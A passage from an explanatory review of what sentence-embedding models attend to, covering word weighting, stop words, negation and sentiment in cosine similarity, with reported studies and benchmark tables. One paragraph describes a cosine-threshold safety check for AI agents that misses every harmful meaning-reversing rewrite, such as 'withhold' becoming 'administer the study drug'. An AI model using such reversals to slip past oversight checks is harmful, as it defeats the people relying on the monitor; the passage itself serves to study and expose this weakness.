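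The match between separators was much weaker in SBERT, which was trained on similarity. SBERT's scores also agree better with human ratings, which fits the idea that similarity training makes a model stop relying on separators, but the two models differ in many other ways. SBERT still had strong matches between nouns in one sentence and the separator in the other.

Models without similarity training often matched identical words. In one example, multilingual BERT linked "eating" with "eating" when both sentences were in English. In the German version, the verb "frisst" contributed less to the similarity, and the article "eine", which was in both sentences, contributed more. When one sentence was in English and the other in German, noun–noun and verb–verb matches became weaker. Cosine similarity also correlated less with human ratings across languages (24.8 to 35.5) than within single languages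 (47.3 to 58.5).

Results on biomedical texts are harder to interpret. In very similar sentence pairs, SBERT's strongest matches included "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancer". The strongest matches for SGPT, which is built on a GPT-style network, included "miR-223" with "regulates". Vasileiou and Eberle conclude that SGPT is better at matching specialist vocabulary. But the dataset has only 100 sentence pairs, SGPT's correlation with expert ratings was just 2.9 points higher than SBERT's, and SGPT's strongest matches also included "regulated" with "of".

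### Informative words get more weight

The preference for nouns may really be a preference for words that reveal what a text is about. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, measured how informative a word w is by its information gain:

KL(w) = Σᵥ P(v | w) log [ P(v | w) / P(v) ]

P(v) is how common the word v is in general, and P(v | w) is how common it is in sentences that contain w. Suppose a language has only two other words, each making up half of all text. If they are still equally common in sentences with "the", the information gain of "the" is 0. If they make up 90% and 10% of the text in sentences with "piano", the information gain of "piano" is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.37.

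The researchers then used integrated gradients to measure how strongly each word affected the sentence embedding. Information gain explained 0.6% of the variation in these weights in MPNet, a general language model, and 21.6% in all-mpnet-base-v2, the similarity model built on it. Most other models showed a similar rise after similarity training. In SBERT, information gain explained about the same share of the variation as in BERT, but the weights rose more steeply with information gain.

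Here the frequency of nouns can't explain the result, because each word has its own weight. SHAP, which doesn't use gradients, showed the same trend. However, about four fifths of the variation remains unexplained. The weights are also unsigned, so they show that a word moves the embedding but not whether it brings the two texts closer together.

Some words score high wherever they appear. Möller and colleagues computed matrices for 148,315 pairs of questions from Quora and recorded the score whenever both questions contained the same word. In the exact model, "2500" averaged 0.399, "anger" 0.236 and "boredom" 0.216. Place names such as "Kerala" and "Pune" also ranked high, while punctuation and the special markers ranked lowest. The rankings in the exact and unmodified models had a correlation of 0.81, although the unmodified model gave much less weight to numbers.

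Some of this could come from question length. A short question divides the similarity among fewer words, so a word that often appears in short questions can have a high average attribution. But the cosine similarities alone show a similar effect. The researchers compared a sentence about a puppy born in some place with a question about how many hurricanes occur there each year. The unmodified model gave the pair a similarity above 0.3 if the place was Auckland or Cambodia, but only 0.13 if it was the USA.

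Möller and colleagues call this a lexical bias. It is undesirable in the hurricane example but may help in search, where two texts that both mention Pune are more likely to be related than two that both mention the USA.

### Stop words in search

Stop words are common words, such as "the" and "of", that carry little information about a text's subject. Opitz and colleagues used XPLAINSIM to check whether a search model ignores them. The model was a version of MiniLM trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. For each stop word in a passage, they summed its attributions over all the words in the query, and 97.6% of these totals were within 0.05 of zero. They conclude that the model has learned to ignore stop words effectively.

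The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as a small score. If a 60-word passage has scores totaling 1.8, the average word scores only 0.03, which is also within 0.05 of zero. Many content words scored near zero too, and the researchers don't report what share of them fell within that range. Small scores can also add up, since 30 stop words scoring 0.02 each would contribute 0.6.

The wider spread of scores for content words, some of which exceeded 1, supports the conclusion better. So does Kurita and colleagues' finding that similarity training reduced the weight of "is" and the full stop in their example sentences, although the weight of "with" hardly changed. Deleting all the stop words from the passages and measuring the change in the cosine would test the claim directly.

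### Why "not" rarely gets a negative score

To study negation, Möller and colleagues took 87 sentences containing "not" from the STS benchmark and compared each with a copy that omitted the word. They expected "not" to have a negative score, since it is the only difference between the texts. It did in only about 16% of cases in the unmodified model and 9% in the exact model. In 90% of cases, "not" accounted for less than 8% of the similarity in the unmodified model and less than 14% in the exact one. They see this as further evidence that sentence encoders mostly ignore negation.

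The attribution scores alone don't justify that conclusion. Deleting "not" makes the two sentences identical and raises their cosine similarity to 1, so including "not" can never increase the similarity. Yet its attribution score was usually positive.

The word "not" can have a positive score even when adding it lowers the similarity. As an invented example, suppose the sentence without "not" has the embedding (1, 0) and the negated sentence has (0.8, 0.6). Adding "not" then lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.8. If the share of "not" in the second embedding is (0.1, 0.6) and the other words' share is (0.7, 0), "not" scores 0.1 and the other words score 0.7.

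Here too, a word's score differs from the effect of deleting it. In a ten-token sentence, an equal share would be 10% per token, so a score just under 8% doesn't mean the model ignored the word.

### What happens to the cosine

Direct tests avoid this problem by comparing the cosines of negated sentences and paraphrases. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) used a program to negate sentences from the STS benchmark and tested ten encoders. All ten usually gave a sentence and its negation a cosine between 0.6 and 1. A sentence that people had rated as very similar to the original got a higher cosine than the negation in 71% of cases with all-mpnet-base-v2, and in 84% with the best model, mxbai-embed-large.

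A harder test combined negation with opposites, so a model had to treat "not cheap" as close to "expensive". Guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time. all-mpnet-base-v2, on which Möller and colleagues based their models, got 31%. Eight newer encoders averaged 59%, and gte-Qwen2-7B, built on a large language model, got 82%.

Search tests have produced similar results. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked. Each document has its own query, and a model succeeds only if it ranks the right document first for both queries.

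| Model | Type | Both queries right |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Bi-encoder | 8.1% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | Bi-encoder | 19.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Bi-encoder | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Bi-encoder | 39.0% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| o3-mini | Language model that reorders results | 77.3% |
| Random order | – | 25.0% |

A model that ignored negation completely would score close to zero, because it would rank the same document higher for both queries and get one of them wrong. Scores below 25% therefore don't mean that the models reverse the meaning. The cross-encoder and the language model process the query and the documents together, which probably helps. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

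### Negation or shared words?

Cao's comparison between paraphrases and negations is weakened by the fact that negating a sentence usually changes one or two words, while a paraphrase can replace most of them. A model might therefore score the negation as more similar because it shares more words with the original.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, August 2026) separated these two effects. It tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks, using sentences that kept or reversed the meaning of an original and shared many or few words with it. It measured the results with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen sentence with the same meaning gets a higher cosine similarity than a randomly chosen one with a reversed meaning, so 0.5 is chance.

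When the reversals shared many words with the original and the paraphrases shared few, as is typical in ordinary writing, the AUROC was 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase. When both shared many words, the two strongest encoders reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90. These encoders respond to a change in meaning, but in ordinary text shared wording can affect the score more. The exact values are uncertain because each task had only ten sentence pairs of each kind.

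The effect can matter in practice. Frias examined a safety check for AI agents that was meant to stop a rewritten instruction if its meaning had changed. The check's threshold was a cosine of 0.60, but all 56 harmful changes had cosines of at least 0.83, so it missed every one. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.96.

### Encoded but outweighed

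Other experiments suggest that embeddings contain information about negation that has little effect on the cosine. Cao gave more weight to the dimensions that best separated paraphrases from negations, without changing the encoders. With weights learned from 1,000 examples, the eight newer encoders improved from 59% to 75% on the test with opposites. Reweighting could help only if the embeddings already contained information about negation.

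*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that compare images with text. Adding "not" to the name of an object moved the text embedding by about 31% of its length. The movements were in similar directions for different objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. The word therefore changes the embedding fairly consistently, but the similarity scores still don't handle negation correctly.

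Opposite adjectives show a similar pattern. Möller and colleagues built sentence pairs from 23 sets of adjectives. For example, they compared "This house is pretty" with one sentence that says "beautiful" and another that says "ugly". They expected opposites to have negative attribution scores. Opposites generally scored lower than synonyms, but rarely below zero.

The lower scores are better evidence than the absence of negative ones. Each comparison uses the same sentence frame, so most effects of the method should be similar for synonyms and opposites. A positive score for "pretty" and "ugly" is also reasonable for a model that measures topic, since both words describe how the house looks. However, the dataset is small, and some of its pairs are not exact opposites, such as "thorough" and "erroneous".

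*Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026) tested whether eleven encoders from 2021 to 2026 distinguish praise from criticism in film reviews. Using the embeddings, a linear classifier could tell the two apart with up to 91.3% accuracy. But the average cosine similarity was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher for sentence pairs with the same sentiment than for pairs with opposite sentiments.

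These margins are small partly because some encoders, such as E5, give almost all pairs of texts similar cosines. A ranking test avoids this problem. Moghadasi used each sentence as a query, ranked the others by cosine, and measured how well the ranking put sentences with the same sentiment first. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which had the best classifier result, scored 64.3 out of 100, while a random order would score about 50.

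Moghadasi's explanation is that sentiment accounts for only about 4% of the variation in this model's embeddings. A classifier can pick out that part, but cosine similarity adds up all the dimensions, so differences in topic outweigh differences in sentiment. Contrastive training may encourage this, because it often rewards a model for placing texts on the same topic close together.

Models can learn to give such differences more weight. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) further trains encoders on contrasting sentences, generated by a large language model, that differ in negation and in how certain they sound. Moghadasi instead added a small network that rearranges the finished embeddings by sentiment, which raised the ranking score of Qwen3-Embedding-4B to 90.3. But the rearranged embeddings lost 38 to 41 points of correlation with human ratings on the STS benchmark.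 Keeping the original embedding alongside the new one reduced the loss to between 2.4 and 12 points.
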